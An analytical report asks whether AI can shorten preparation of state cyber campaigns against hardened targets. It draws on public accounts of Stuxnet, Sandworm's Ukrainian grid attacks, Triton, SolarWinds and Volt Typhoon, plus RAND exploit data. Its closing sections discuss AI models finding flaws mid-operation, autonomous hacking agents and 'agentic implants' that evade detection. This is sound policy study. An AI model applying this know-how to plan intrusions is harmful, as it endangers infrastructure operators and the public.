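# Can AI cut the preparation of state cyber campaigns from years to weeks?

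## What preparing a state cyber campaign involves

A state cyber campaign is a government's sustained effort to break into another country's computers to steal secrets, disable systems or damage machinery. The visible part is usually short. *Six Myths About Offensive Cyber Operations* (Ramsey and Colletti, 2020), a paper by staff of the US military's Cyber Command, compares the belief that cyber attacks happen instantly to timing an airstrike from the moment the bomb leaves the plane. An operation can last several hours, but it follows weeks, months or years of intelligence gathering and tool building. The best-known cases, such as the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took years to prepare.

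Preparation is everything an attacker does between deciding to become able to attack a target and being ready to launch. AI may shorten it. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found flaws, some decades old, in all the main operating systems and browsers. If AI can do that part of a hacker's job, it might speed up the rest too. A cut in the calendar time of preparation is called compression, and in the strongest version of the idea, preparation falls from years to weeks.

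### A guarded factory

Suppose a state wants to be able to stop production at a rival's munitions plant on a day of its choosing. The plant's offices use ordinary computers with email and web access. The production line depends on operational technology (computers that run physical equipment), which sits on a separate network with no direct route from the internet. Management installs patches promptly, gives each account only the permissions its owner needs, and pays people to watch for intruders. These defenses make the plant a hardened target.

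To get in, the attackers look for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do things they shouldn't be able to do. An exploit is the working code or method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. If the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day. No patch exists for it, so the plant's prompt patching doesn't help. Attackers can often get in without a software flaw. Ramsey and Colletti list other ways in, including passwords obtained by deceiving staff and a co-opted insider.

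Access means a usable presence inside the target's systems, and a foothold is the first such presence. The effect is the result the operation is meant to achieve. *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret 2012 White House directive that Edward Snowden later leaked, uses "effect" to mean manipulating, disrupting or destroying computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control, and treats intelligence gathering separately as "cyber collection". This report also counts stolen data as an effect. In the factory example, the effect is a stopped production line.

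### From reconnaissance to effect

The best-known breakdown of the work is the Cyber Kill Chain, which researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin devised at the start of the 2010s to help defenders. Rob Joyce, who ran the US National Security Agency's (NSA) hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, at the time, gave a list from the attackers' side in a conference talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016). *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* (Schneier, 2016) lists his six phases, one of which is the installation of tools. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict and later a White House adviser on AI, based a paper on the talk. A later version of Joyce's list has five stages: reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, lateral movement and effect. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, gave this version in a 2026 ChinaTalk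 podcast, *Mythos and National Power*.

Reconnaissance of the factory starts with small pieces of public information. Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a fictional munitions plant much like this one. In his example, a job advertisement names an IT administrator and reveals which systems the plant uses, a supplier lists the plant as a customer, and a newspaper photograph shows the equipment on the production line. None of these details gives the attackers access, but together they show which technologies the plant depends on and whom it trusts. The attackers can also scan the plant's internet-facing machines to learn what software runs on them.

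Initial access is the break-in, and it often comes through people. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) cites a Verizon study in which the median company received more than 90 percent of its detected malicious code by email. For example, a purchasing clerk might open a malicious attachment and give the attackers control of one office computer.

Persistence means keeping access over time without the defenders noticing or removing it. The attackers need a channel for sending orders to their code that looks like normal traffic. Buchanan and colleagues describe HAMMERTOSS, malware that a Russian group used in 2015. It picked up its instructions from Twitter and from pictures on the code-hosting site GitHub, but only during working hours, when office staff would be visiting such sites anyway. Persistence in the everyday sense matters too. Schneier passes on a colleague's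 note from Joyce's talk that state hackers keep trying and will use a temporary opening, such as a defence that someone has briefly switched off.

Lateral movement is the attackers' spread from one compromised machine to others in the same network. They usually need to gain more powerful permissions along the way, for instance by capturing an administrator's password. They might move from the clerk's computer to a file server, then to an engineer's workstation, and finally to a device that communicates with the production line.

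Joyce's unit existed to deliver foreign intelligence, so his last phase consisted of collecting data and carrying it out. An effect such as stopping a factory's production line takes a second project. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack on industrial equipment into two parts. The first is the intrusion, which is close to ordinary espionage. In the second, the attackers build something tailored to the particular plant and test it on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy. Only brazen attackers would experiment on the live plant, because even a routine scan can accidentally knock out communications on a control network and expose the operation. Assante and Lee expect that building and testing may cause a significant delay between the intrusion and the attack.

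The size of the gap depends on the effect the government has ordered. Assante and Lee rate jamming a control system as much easier than making the process misbehave in a planned way. But defenders would quickly notice a crash. Tuncdogan points out that they would then isolate and harden the affected systems, and the attackers would lose what they had slowly gained. A state that wants output to fall for months needs a subtler attack, which requires learning more about the plant.

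### Why the stages form a loop

Readers who treat the five stages as a strict sequence will underestimate the work. Tuncdogan writes that attackers return to reconnaissance after every successful step. Buchanan and colleagues, who use a slightly different list of six steps, concede that such models make operations look "overly linear".

After breaking into the clerk's computer, the attackers have to study the plant again, because they can now see things that weren't visible from outside. These include the internal mail system, some shared folders and the names of a few servers, and the attackers know almost nothing about any of them. The clerk's account can do little more than read mail and place orders. The mail might reveal that an outside contractor services the production machines through a remote login. The contractor's login is a new target, with its own software and weaknesses, and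 getting it takes another round of reconnaissance, access and persistence. If they succeed, the attackers reach another unfamiliar part of the network.

If the plant's security staff notice the intruders on a server, they may take it offline or harden it, which would set the intruders back several rounds of the loop.

The length of preparation depends on how long each round takes and how many rounds are needed, and nobody outside the plant knows the number of rounds in advance. A tool that saves two days per round saves 20 days over ten rounds. A well-defended plant requires more rounds than a weakly defended one, so tests of a single break-in are a poor guide to the whole campaign.

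### Three clocks

Reports that an operation "took years" can refer to quite different stretches of time.

The build clock measures the time needed to make the exploits, the malware and the tailored attack on the production line, and to test that they work. The access clock runs from the attackers' first look at the plant until they have a presence where they need it. The holding clock runs from when everything is ready until an order comes, if one ever does. Gaining access in advance and holding it for later use is called prepositioning. Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* interprets the "Typhoon" intrusions into American civilian infrastructure as prepositioning that would let an adversary delay US forces in a crisis.

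Building the attack and gaining access overlap only partly. A state can stockpile exploits for common software years before it knows this factory exists, but attackers usually design the tailored attack from documents they have stolen from the plant. Much of the work on a cyber attack therefore has to happen inside the adversary's network. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) contrasts this with missiles and nuclear weapons, which also take years but which a country can develop almost entirely on its own territory.

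Dwell time, the period an intruder is inside before discovery, is a bad measure of preparation because it includes any waiting after the attack is ready and leaves out the work done before the break-in. Suppose attackers spend four weeks outside a plant's network finding a way in, six weeks inside reaching the engineers' files, and ten weeks using those files to build and test the attack. Then they wait a hundred weeks. Preparation took 20 weeks, but investigators who find the intruders on the last day will report a dwell time of 116 weeks. If AI cut the first two stages from ten weeks to one, preparation would still take 11 weeks, because building and testing would take as long as before.

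Holding a prepared attack in reserve also takes work. Ramsey and Colletti warn that a changed password, a software update or a rearranged network can ruin an attack that took years to develop. The attackers then have to repeat some of the preparation to stay ready. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that when the order comes, the attackers' tools and access may not match the target that leaders want to hit.

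### The claim under test

The strong claim is that with AI a state can go from no access to a usable effect against a hardened target within weeks. This excludes easier cases, in which the state already has access, gains access but no usable effect, attacks a poorly defended target, or takes longer.

"No access" means the state starts with no foothold, no stolen passwords and no recruited insider. It may use its general stock of exploits and tools, since any serious cyber power has one, but nothing made for this factory. An attack that takes an afternoon but relies on access gained three years earlier is not evidence of shorter preparation.

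A "usable effect" is one that a government could order with some confidence about what will happen. A government can easily prepare an operation faster if it gives up that confidence. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, finds that the speed, intensity and control of cyber operations tend to trade off against one another, so a hurried operation may do little or hit the wrong system. Flooding a website with traffic until it fails needs hardly any preparation, but Buchanan and Cunningham cite Iran's 2012 attacks of this kind on American banks as an example of how little it achieves.

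"Within weeks" means calendar time, which includes meetings and approvals as well as hacking. Insiders disagree about how much the meetings and approvals matter. Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, draws on more than 20 years in American cyber operations and blames delays on centralised approvals and a shortage of people who can adapt tools on the spot. Ramsey and Colletti respond to such complaints by arguing that the technical obstacles are much larger than the legal and administrative ones. The two sides disagree less about the factory than they seem to. Neslony wants cyber support within 30 minutes for emergencies such as a hostage rescue, but still says that high-end effects against hardened targets take months or years.

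"Hardened" excludes a plant whose production controls are exposed to the internet, where attackers could skip most of the intrusion. Looser forms of the claim are much easier to defend. *Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that future AI systems could run entire cyberattacks at machine speed. That could become true of attacks on thousands of badly defended companies even if a hardened plant still took as long to break into as before.

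Crisis planners currently have to assume that AI cannot cut preparation to weeks. Buchanan and Cunningham judge that starting preparation once a crisis has begun is "almost certainly too late", and the US military's definition of a crisis, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022), allows for little or no warning. If weeks were enough, states would have less need to stay inside each other's networks in peacetime, but more of their break-ins would happen during periods of tension, when a discovered intrusion looks most like the start of an attack. Deterrence could also change. A cyber threat specific enough to frighten a rival also reveals what the rival needs to repair, and a state that could regain access within weeks would lose less by making such a threat. Preparation time also determines whether a state could stop a rival's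 AI project by cyber means. If preparation takes years, the state must break in long before it knows whether the project is worth stopping, rather than waiting to find out, as it could if preparation took weeks.

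## How long past state operations took, and where the time went

The best-documented state cyber attacks took from about a month to about three years to prepare. Writing exploits seems to account for little of that time. In the slow operations, the attackers spent more of it learning how a particular target worked, reaching the right machines and testing. In the Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon, the attackers spent most of the reported years staying inside networks they had already entered.

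Outsiders inferred most of these dates from traces, such as the registration of a web address or the first malicious email. A government's decision to begin leaves no such trace, so the operation usually started before the first known date, and nobody outside the government can estimate well how long before.

### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report from the security company Symantec, analyse the oldest version recovered so far. The attackers registered web addresses for its control servers in November 2005, and somebody submitted a copy to a public malware scanning service in November 2007. Most of the date stamps inside the code point to around 2001 and look unreliable.

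Officials told the journalist David Sanger that the impetus came slightly later, in 2006, when President George W. Bush saw few good options for dealing with Iran (Sanger, 2012, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*). The first step was a beacon, code that mapped the plant's control computers and sent the map back to the NSA. The mapping took months. The NSA and Israel's Unit 8200 then wrote and tested the worm, and the first attacks came in 2008.

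These dates don't quite fit together, since the server addresses were registered before the initiative they supposedly served. Perhaps technical staff started work before the president was involved, or Stuxnet used addresses that someone had registered for another purpose. Preparation took between two and three years if counted from November 2005 to the first attacks, but could have taken little more than one year if counted from 2006.

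Much of the work was useful against only one plant. Iran's centrifuges were an old and unreliable design, so its engineers had improvised a system to keep production going when some broke. Some valves isolated a failing centrifuge from its cascade, a group of 164 connected machines, and others released the pressure that built up when several failed together. According to *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017), the first version of the attack used this protection system against the centrifuges by closing valves to raise the pressure.

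The code therefore had to recognise Natanz in some detail. McDonald and colleagues found that it read the labels engineers had given to individual valves and sensors, and was written for 15 stages, each with a set maximum number of centrifuges. It also waited until the process had settled. One condition was that at least one cascade had been running for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. To learn these details, the attackers needed the beacon's maps and, according to Sanger, Israel's deep intelligence about operations at the plant.

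They also needed centrifuges they could destroy in tests. Libya had given up its nuclear programme in 2003 and handed over machines of the same design, which the US government stored in Tennessee. Sanger writes that the operation borrowed some of these and spread the tests over several national laboratories, so that even trusted nuclear workers wouldn't work out their purpose. After several false starts the worm destroyed a centrifuge, and towards the end of Bush's term officials laid the rubble on a table in the White House Situation Room. These tests changed the speed of the centrifuges, as the later versions of Stuxnet did, while version 0.5 closed valves. At least part of the testing may therefore have been for the second design, not the first.

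Natanz had no connection to the internet. Sanger's sources say that spies and unwitting staff carried the code inside, at first on thumb drives. Stuxnet 0.5 spread only by infecting project files for Siemens' engineering software, which engineers copy and share as part of their jobs. It exploited a flaw in that software but none in Windows. Stuxnet's Windows exploits appear only in the versions from 2009 and 2010. If version 0.5 carried out the first attacks, as its dates suggest, a shortage of Windows zero-days can't have delayed them.

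The figure of about five years that some accounts give for Stuxnet includes the attacks as well as the preparation. The worm struck repeatedly from 2008 to 2010, and Van Dine notes that it usually struck about once a month so that the damage would look like ordinary breakdowns. The attackers also kept revising it, compiling a new version on 22 June 2009, twelve days before the old one was due to stop spreading, and two more on 1 March and 14 April 2010. The change in 2009 was large. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* contrasts the complex early attack on pressure with a comparatively simple later one on rotor speed.

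Sanger reports an even faster turnaround in the summer of 2010, when President Obama decided to continue although the worm had escaped onto the internet. Sanger writes that another version brought down just under 1,000 centrifuges within a week. The date is doubtful, because *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) finds that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Sanger's sources may have merged separate attacks. The compile dates are better evidence, and they are six weeks apart for the last two known versions. By then the attackers had spent most of the preparation years getting a map of the plant, a place to test and a way in.

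### Attacks on power grids and a safety system

On 23 December 2015, a unit of Russian military intelligence known as Sandworm cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for several hours. Assante, Lee and Tim Conway analysed the attack in a 2016 report for the training organisation SANS and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The attackers had sent malicious emails to staff months earlier, by most accounts in the spring. They captured passwords, entered through the companies' remote-access systems and, on the day of the attack, used the operators' own control software to open the circuit breakers.

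Opening the breakers required no exploit and hardly any custom code. The attackers did write malicious firmware (a device's built-in software) for the equipment that linked the control centres to the substations. Installing it stopped operators from closing the breakers remotely, so crews had to drive out and close them by hand. According to the SANS report, the attackers probably had similar equipment to test the firmware on, and their patient study of the networks was a greater strength than their tools. Most of the eight or nine months was therefore access time, although nobody knows how long the attackers had been able to cut the power before they chose to do so.

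Sandworm attacked again on 17 December 2016, at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. This time it used custom malware, which the security company ESET named Industroyer and described in 2017. The malware could use four of the protocols that grid equipment runs on, so it could send commands to the breakers without a human operator. If Sandworm began coding after the first attack, it built the malware in just under a year at most. But it may have begun earlier, and public reports give different dates for when it entered the transmission company's network.

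The second attack seems to have partly failed. The industrial security company Dragos later argued that the attackers also meant to disable protective relays, devices that cut the current before it damages equipment. If operators had restored power with the relays disabled, the grid might have suffered lasting damage. But the relay module contained a basic addressing mistake, so its messages never arrived. A realistic rehearsal would probably have caught the mistake, but Sandworm had either skipped one or lacked the equipment for it.

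In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are meant to shut the plant down before it explodes or leaks toxic gas. FireEye, the security company that investigated, linked the attack to a Russian government research institute. It found that the intruders had been in the plant owner's networks for almost a year before they reached the safety system's engineering workstation. *MIT Technology Review* later reported that they had been in the corporate network since 2014, which would make it about three years.

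It is harder to tell how long the attackers took to build the attack. The controllers used a protocol that the manufacturer had never published, so FireEye thought the attackers had probably worked it out for themselves. According to a 2022 US indictment, the main work on the safety controllers took place between May and September 2017. The attackers accidentally tripped the plant's safety shutdown in June and again in August, and the second shutdown led to their discovery. They hadn't finished their preparations, so the operation may have needed more than three years, though they may also not have been in a hurry.

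### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Russia's foreign intelligence service used the software company SolarWinds to spy on the company's customers. According to SolarWinds' investigation, the intruders were inside by 4 September 2019. Eight days later they began inserting harmless test code into Orion, its network management product, and continued this trial until early November. They compiled the real backdoor on 20 February 2020, and customers started downloading it in an official update in late March. Microsoft's investigators thought the intruders began hands-on work inside selected customers' networks around May.

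The SolarWinds attackers took about eight months to get from the first known break-in to the first stolen data, and they spent nearly two of those months testing whether anybody would notice a change to the software. SolarWinds later found signs of reconnaissance from January 2019, which would double the total. But this preparation covered many targets at once. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update containing the backdoor, and the attackers picked out around a hundred of them, including nine US federal agencies. For one of those agencies, the theft may have started only weeks after the backdoor arrived. The attackers were discovered in December 2020, after more than half a year of spying, which counts as the operation's effect rather than its preparation.

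The distinction between preparing an operation and holding access matters most for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that entered American energy, water, transport and communications networks. In a February 2024 advisory, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that the group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years. This figure is a dwell time, and it would have been shorter if defenders had found the intruders sooner, but articles often cite it to show how long such operations take.

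The advisory contains one better measure of how long the work took. At a water utility, the intruders took nine months to move from their first entry to a file server, the machine that manages everyone's logins, and eventually a server next to the equipment that controls the water. Nine months is an upper limit, because the group deliberately moved slowly and used the network's own administrative tools to avoid attention. At another victim, it copied the password database from three login servers over four years. An intruder who intends to stay has to keep collecting passwords because they change.

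No public report describes a tailored attack that Volt Typhoon had built and tested for any of these utilities. The group may have one, or it may plan to rely on something cruder, such as switching equipment off. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether the five years gave China a usable attack or only a good position from which to start building one.

### Operations that took months or weeks

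Glowing Symphony, the American operation against Islamic State's media arm, took about half a year to prepare. US Cyber Command set up a task force in the spring of 2016 and launched the operation that November. Participants told the American broadcaster NPR in 2019 that the team had noticed the group's worldwide propaganda ran through about ten accounts and servers. Operators got in with help from a phishing email, quietly extended their access, and on the night of the operation locked the administrators out and deleted their files.

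Some of the six months went to a dispute among American agencies. Several of the servers were in countries friendly to the United States, and the *Washington Post* reported that the agencies disagreed over whether to warn those governments first. The public record doesn't show how long the team was ready and waiting. Neslony says the campaign against Islamic State took months to produce results, after which senior defence officials concluded that cyber operations were inherently slow and began planning without them. The propagandists' systems were presumably easier to break into than a guarded factory's, so even an operation against an easy target can be slow.

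Iran's attack on the Las Vegas Sands casino company was much quicker, and its trigger is unusually clear. In October 2013 the company's owner, Sheldon Adelson, publicly suggested that the United States should explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reconstructed what followed. Hackers began testing passwords at a Sands casino in Pennsylvania in early January 2014. On 1 February they got into a poorly protected web server there, and they soon found a headquarters engineer's login. On 10 February they wiped computers across the company with a program of roughly 150 lines. US intelligence later blamed the Iranian government.

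The attackers caused the damage about five weeks after their first known probe and nine days after gaining a foothold. Even if Iran's leaders gave the order on the day of Adelson's speech, the operation took less than 16 weeks. So in 2014 a state could already go from no access to a destructive effect in weeks, without AI. But Sands wasn't a hardened target. It had a handful of security staff for thousands of machines, and the attackers only wanted to break as many computers as they could.

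A more troubling quick operation came in October 2022, when Sandworm again cut power in Ukraine, this time during a wave of missile strikes. The security company Mandiant found that the intrusion had begun by June. After the attackers reached the system that supervised a substation, they may have needed only about two months, according to Mandiant, to prepare the part of the attack that opened the breakers. They seem to have had it ready up to three weeks before they used it, perhaps because they were waiting for the missile strikes.

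Sandworm saved time in 2022 by sending commands to a program that the control system's manufacturer had already installed, rather than writing its own software to communicate with grid equipment as it had in 2016. The operation took roughly four months, even though the target was a working electricity company in a country that had been defending itself against Sandworm for years. Mandiant couldn't determine how the attackers first got in, so it may have taken longer.

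### The three clocks compared

The table divides each operation's time among the build, access and holding clocks. The periods often overlap, so they can't simply be added up.

| Operation | Build | Access | Holding | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, first attacks in 2008 | Probably most of 1–3 years, with tests on real centrifuges | Months of mapping, before and during the building | No long wait known | Date of the first access to Natanz |
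| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Little: custom firmware | About 8 months | Unknown | When the attackers could first have cut the power |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Under a year if it began after the 2015 attack | Unknown | Unknown | Start of both the coding and the intrusion |
| Triton, 2017 | Unknown, and unfinished | Almost 1 year, or about 3 by another account | None | The intended effect |
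| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | 5–6 months, inside SolarWinds | About 8 months, including the building | None known | Length of the earlier reconnaissance |
| Volt Typhoon, found from 2023 | No tailored attack known | Up to 9 months at one utility | Up to 5 years or more, including access | Whether any effect was ready |
| Glowing Symphony, 2016 | Within the same 6 months as access | About 6 months | Unknown | Time lost to approvals |
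| Las Vegas Sands, 2014 | Probably days | About 5 weeks | None | Date of the decision |
| Ukrainian substation, October 2022 | About 2 months | Within a total of about 4 months | Up to 3 weeks | Method and date of the first entry |

The operations that took a long time to build were those meant to cause subtle or physical damage. When attackers wanted to steal data, wipe computers or open breakers, they spent most of the preparation gaining access. Stuxnet is the clearest case of attackers spending years on building, and the only one in which they are known to have rehearsed on a replica of the target.

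### How long it takes to write an exploit

Most debate about AI and hacking concerns vulnerabilities and exploits, so it matters how much of the preparation for past operations went into them. The best public data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by RAND, an American research institute. The study uses the records of a private group of exploit developers that RAND calls BUSBY. These records cover more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of which were still publicly unknown when the data ended.

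For 159 of the exploits, the records include the day a researcher found the flaw and the day a fully working exploit was ready. The median gap was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less and 71 percent took no more than 31 days, while a tenth took over 90 days. The slowest took 955 days, though developers may not have worked on it continuously, since they sometimes put a difficult flaw aside until a customer wanted an exploit for it. Reliability problems also caused delays, as with one exploit that kept working in the laboratory but failing in real use.

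Writing one exploit in 22 days takes up 3 percent of a two-year preparation. Writing four in sequence would take 88 days, or 12 percent, but a team could write them in parallel. A state that already has suitable exploits needs no time for this step. Even if AI had cut exploit writing to an afternoon in 2006, Stuxnet's planners would still have had to map Natanz, find a courier and destroy some centrifuges.

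Three gaps in the data weaken this argument. The 22 days leave out the time needed to find the flaw, which BUSBY didn't record. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw generally takes longer than writing the exploit. Most of the exploits target general-purpose products such as Windows and Linux, so they are weak evidence about the specialised controllers in a factory. The data also come from only one group, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the dataset is small and may be unrepresentative.

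If finding flaws took many months, AI that finds them in hours would save much more than 3 percent, at least for a state with no stockpile of them. The serious cyber powers probably had one. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Some of the operations above also made much of their progress with stolen passwords. Sandworm opened the Ukrainian breakers in 2015 without exploiting any flaw in them.

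Stockpiling works because zero-days can stay secret for years. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an average of 6.9 years passes between BUSBY's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so they estimated the average by fitting a statistical model to 127 exploits, both disclosed and still secret. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.8 percent of the stockpile. That figure leaves out flaws that others, such as rival spy agencies, found and kept secret.

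A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months, well short of the average. If an operation depends on four exploits, each with a 75 percent chance of lasting that long, the chance that all four will last is only about 32 percent, assuming the losses are independent. Planners of slow operations therefore have reason to keep spares or choose their exploits late.

A later RAND study for the US Marine Corps, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, found shorter lifespans. Among the categories it highlights, flaws in the infrastructure software that companies run lasted longest, at about three years on average. The study measures lifespan differently, from the last major software release before somebody discovered the flaw to the patch. It also covers only flaws that came to light, which leaves out the long-lived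 ones that are still secret.

Keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost the Marines an estimated $125 million to $375 million over five years. Small updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, and any of them might break an exploit. A state pays for this upkeep as long as it holds an attack in reserve. Faster exploit writing would reduce this cost, even where it did little to shorten the original preparation.

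### Why famous cases mislead

Famous cases tend to exaggerate how long state operations usually take to prepare. Stuxnet became famous because it was elaborate, new and destructive, and elaborate operations take longer. An operation in which a government guesses a password and wipes some computers five weeks later gets much less attention. However, the strong claim concerns hardened targets, for which the elaborate cases may be the right comparison. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, argues that Stuxnet shaped an academic field's ideas about what cyber operations are for. The record of Stuxnet behind those ideas is partial, because the operation is classified and most of the story comes from selected leaks and the study of captured code.

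The record is also missing operations that nobody caught, and these could push the estimate in either direction. Patient attackers may be better at staying hidden, in which case some of the slowest operations are still secret. Fast16, sabotage malware from 2005 that tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software, became public only in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, the researchers who discovered it found evidence that it may have been American, like Stuxnet. If so, the Stuxnet team may have started with experience, and perhaps code, that the Stuxnet timeline leaves out. McDonald and colleagues had already found that Stuxnet version 0.5 was partly based on a separate malware platform, Flamer.

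Past operations may also have been slow because nobody needed them to be fast. Aanonsen quotes a version of this argument from Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, responding to Maschmeyer's claim that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control. Healey suggested that the operations Maschmeyer studied looked limited partly because states hadn't been willing to take bigger risks. A government fighting for survival might accept more risk and get more done. If he is right, the durations in the table show how long states chose to take, and the minimum could be much shorter.

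Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine is an example of an experienced attacker working under extreme pressure. *Russia's War in Ukraine* (Black 2023), a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, dates Russia's active preparation from March 2021, almost a year before the invasion. Russian hackers mostly used simple methods such as stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities. They also reactivated old intrusions, some dormant since 2019. In the first days of the war they used up much of this access destroying data at dozens of Ukrainian organisations.

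Reported attacks then paused for a long time. Black thinks Russia had used up its access faster than it could replace it. When the attacks resumed, they were more scattered and opportunistic, and the operators probably had no time to explore the networks they had just entered. His evidence is limited to publicly reported incidents, and Ukraine kept many others secret. Ukraine's defenders also had strong foreign help, which would have slowed Russia down however well its operators worked.

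Wartime urgency produced faster operations, but most of them were shallow. The best result Sandworm is known to have achieved in an operation begun during the war is the power cut of October 2022, which took four months to prepare. It is a fairer baseline for AI than Stuxnet because the attackers had every reason to be quick but still had to reach and understand an industrial system. Going from four months to a few weeks would be a reduction of about three-quarters or more, which is large but much smaller than "from years to weeks" implies. An attack as subtle as Stuxnet would need a far larger reduction, and no known wartime operation has come close to preparing one quickly.

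## The case that AI can cut preparation to weeks

None of the writers discussed here says outright that AI can cut preparation to weeks, so the best case for it combines several of their arguments. Some argue that AI can speed up every stage of an operation and do the work of experts whom governments can't hire enough of. Neslony, the retiring American cyber officer, blames much of the slowness on how his own side organises its operations. If all of them are right, past operations took longer than necessary, and future ones could be much faster still.

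### Help at every stage

Around 2020, Ben Buchanan went through Joyce's stages of an intrusion and concluded that AI could, in theory, help with each. On ChinaTalk, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, he said the evidence for this had become much stronger. Besides finding old flaws, the model had completed a simulated network intrusion that would have taken a human ten hours. The podcast disclosed that Buchanan advises Anthropic.

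Michael Sulmeyer agreed, and thought AI might help most with persistence. Intruders avoid notice by blending in with a network's normal activity, which is hard for people to do remotely. A model could learn, for instance, when the munitions plant's engineers usually log in, and act only at those times. Sulmeyer didn't say how much time this would save, but it could be a lot, because intruders who hide better can move faster at the same risk of discovery. Volt Typhoon took up to nine months to cross one water utility's network, partly because it moved slowly to avoid attention.

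Sulmeyer expected the effect stage to gain less. AI might help spies extract more data in less time, he said, but they would still just be extracting data. Sabotage may be different. Buchanan recalled Sandworm's automated attack on the Ukrainian grid in 2016, which partly failed. He thought Mythos might be able to make industrial controllers do physical damage, and that if it couldn't, the next model could. That is a guess, and past evidence suggests this part of the work is the hardest to speed up. Stuxnet's makers seem to have spent much of their time designing and testing the damage.

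Neither man estimated how much shorter preparation would become. Buchanan thought a state with such a model should probably use it for spying and quiet prepositioning, which require patience. Both also expected old defences, such as cutting a factory's production network off from its office network, to keep working. Their view supports the claim that AI would speed up preparation in general, but not that it would cut it from years to weeks.

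### Finding flaws during the operation

States have usually collected exploits before they needed them. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) suggest that attackers could instead look for flaws during an operation.

This matters because attackers often can't know in advance which exploits they will need. A team can write several at once only if it knows what software it will encounter. At the munitions plant, for example, the attackers learn which remote-login product the contractor uses only after reading the clerk's mail.

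Suppose attackers run into four unfamiliar products and have no exploit for any of them. They would have to write the exploits one after another, which would take 88 days at RAND's median of 22 days each. If AI could find each flaw and write the exploit in a day, all four would take four days. That would save the attackers about 12 weeks, or much more if finding each flaw used to take months.

Adkins and her co-authors, including Bruce Schneier, who wrote up Joyce's talk, think an AI agent is already useful if it beats people on speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They expect agents to win on all four eventually, though they call their projections speculation. In October 2025 they thought the most skilled hackers would probably keep an edge for now. The best state units employ many of those hackers, so on this view they would gain less from AI at first than weaker units would. Six months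 later, Buchanan put Mythos close to the very best human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and ahead of some of them, so the edge may not have lasted long.

### Many agents in place of a small team

*Tipping the Scales* says a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and suggests that sufficiently capable AI could remove this bottleneck. Ten people working 40 hours a week would need ten weeks to do 4,000 hours of work, and a hundred people would need one week if the work could be divided perfectly. A government is unlikely to assign a hundred elite hackers to attack one factory, but it could run a hundred copies of a model.

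Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, make the fullest version of this argument in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. They think a shortage of skilled operators often limits what states can do, and their example is the decline in Russia's cyber operations soon after it invaded Ukraine. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment describes that decline much as Black does.

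The researchers expect "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" to relax this limit. They use the term only for systems that could run, without human help, an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. They think such systems could be feasible before the end of the decade if current trends continue. A single deployment might do the work of an organisation, and an attacker could use it against every bank or energy company in a country at once.

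In an attack on one factory, the extra labour would help most with finding a way in. A human team might investigate the munitions plant's suppliers a few at a time, while a large group of agents could investigate them all at once and attack the weakest first. But some of the work has to happen in order, however many agents the attackers have. None of them can study the engineers' files until one has reached the engineers' computers.

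AI could also shorten the time spent studying those files. The same researchers describe "agentic implants", small AI models or supporting software that attackers install on a compromised machine to make decisions there. An implant could read documents on the machine without waiting for instructions through a hidden channel, and send back only the useful ones, which is less conspicuous than copying everything. This might save weeks for a saboteur searching hundreds of thousands of files for the wiring plans of one production line. The researchers don't estimate how much time implants would save, and they say it isn't yet clear how autonomous agents will change the balance between attackers and defenders.

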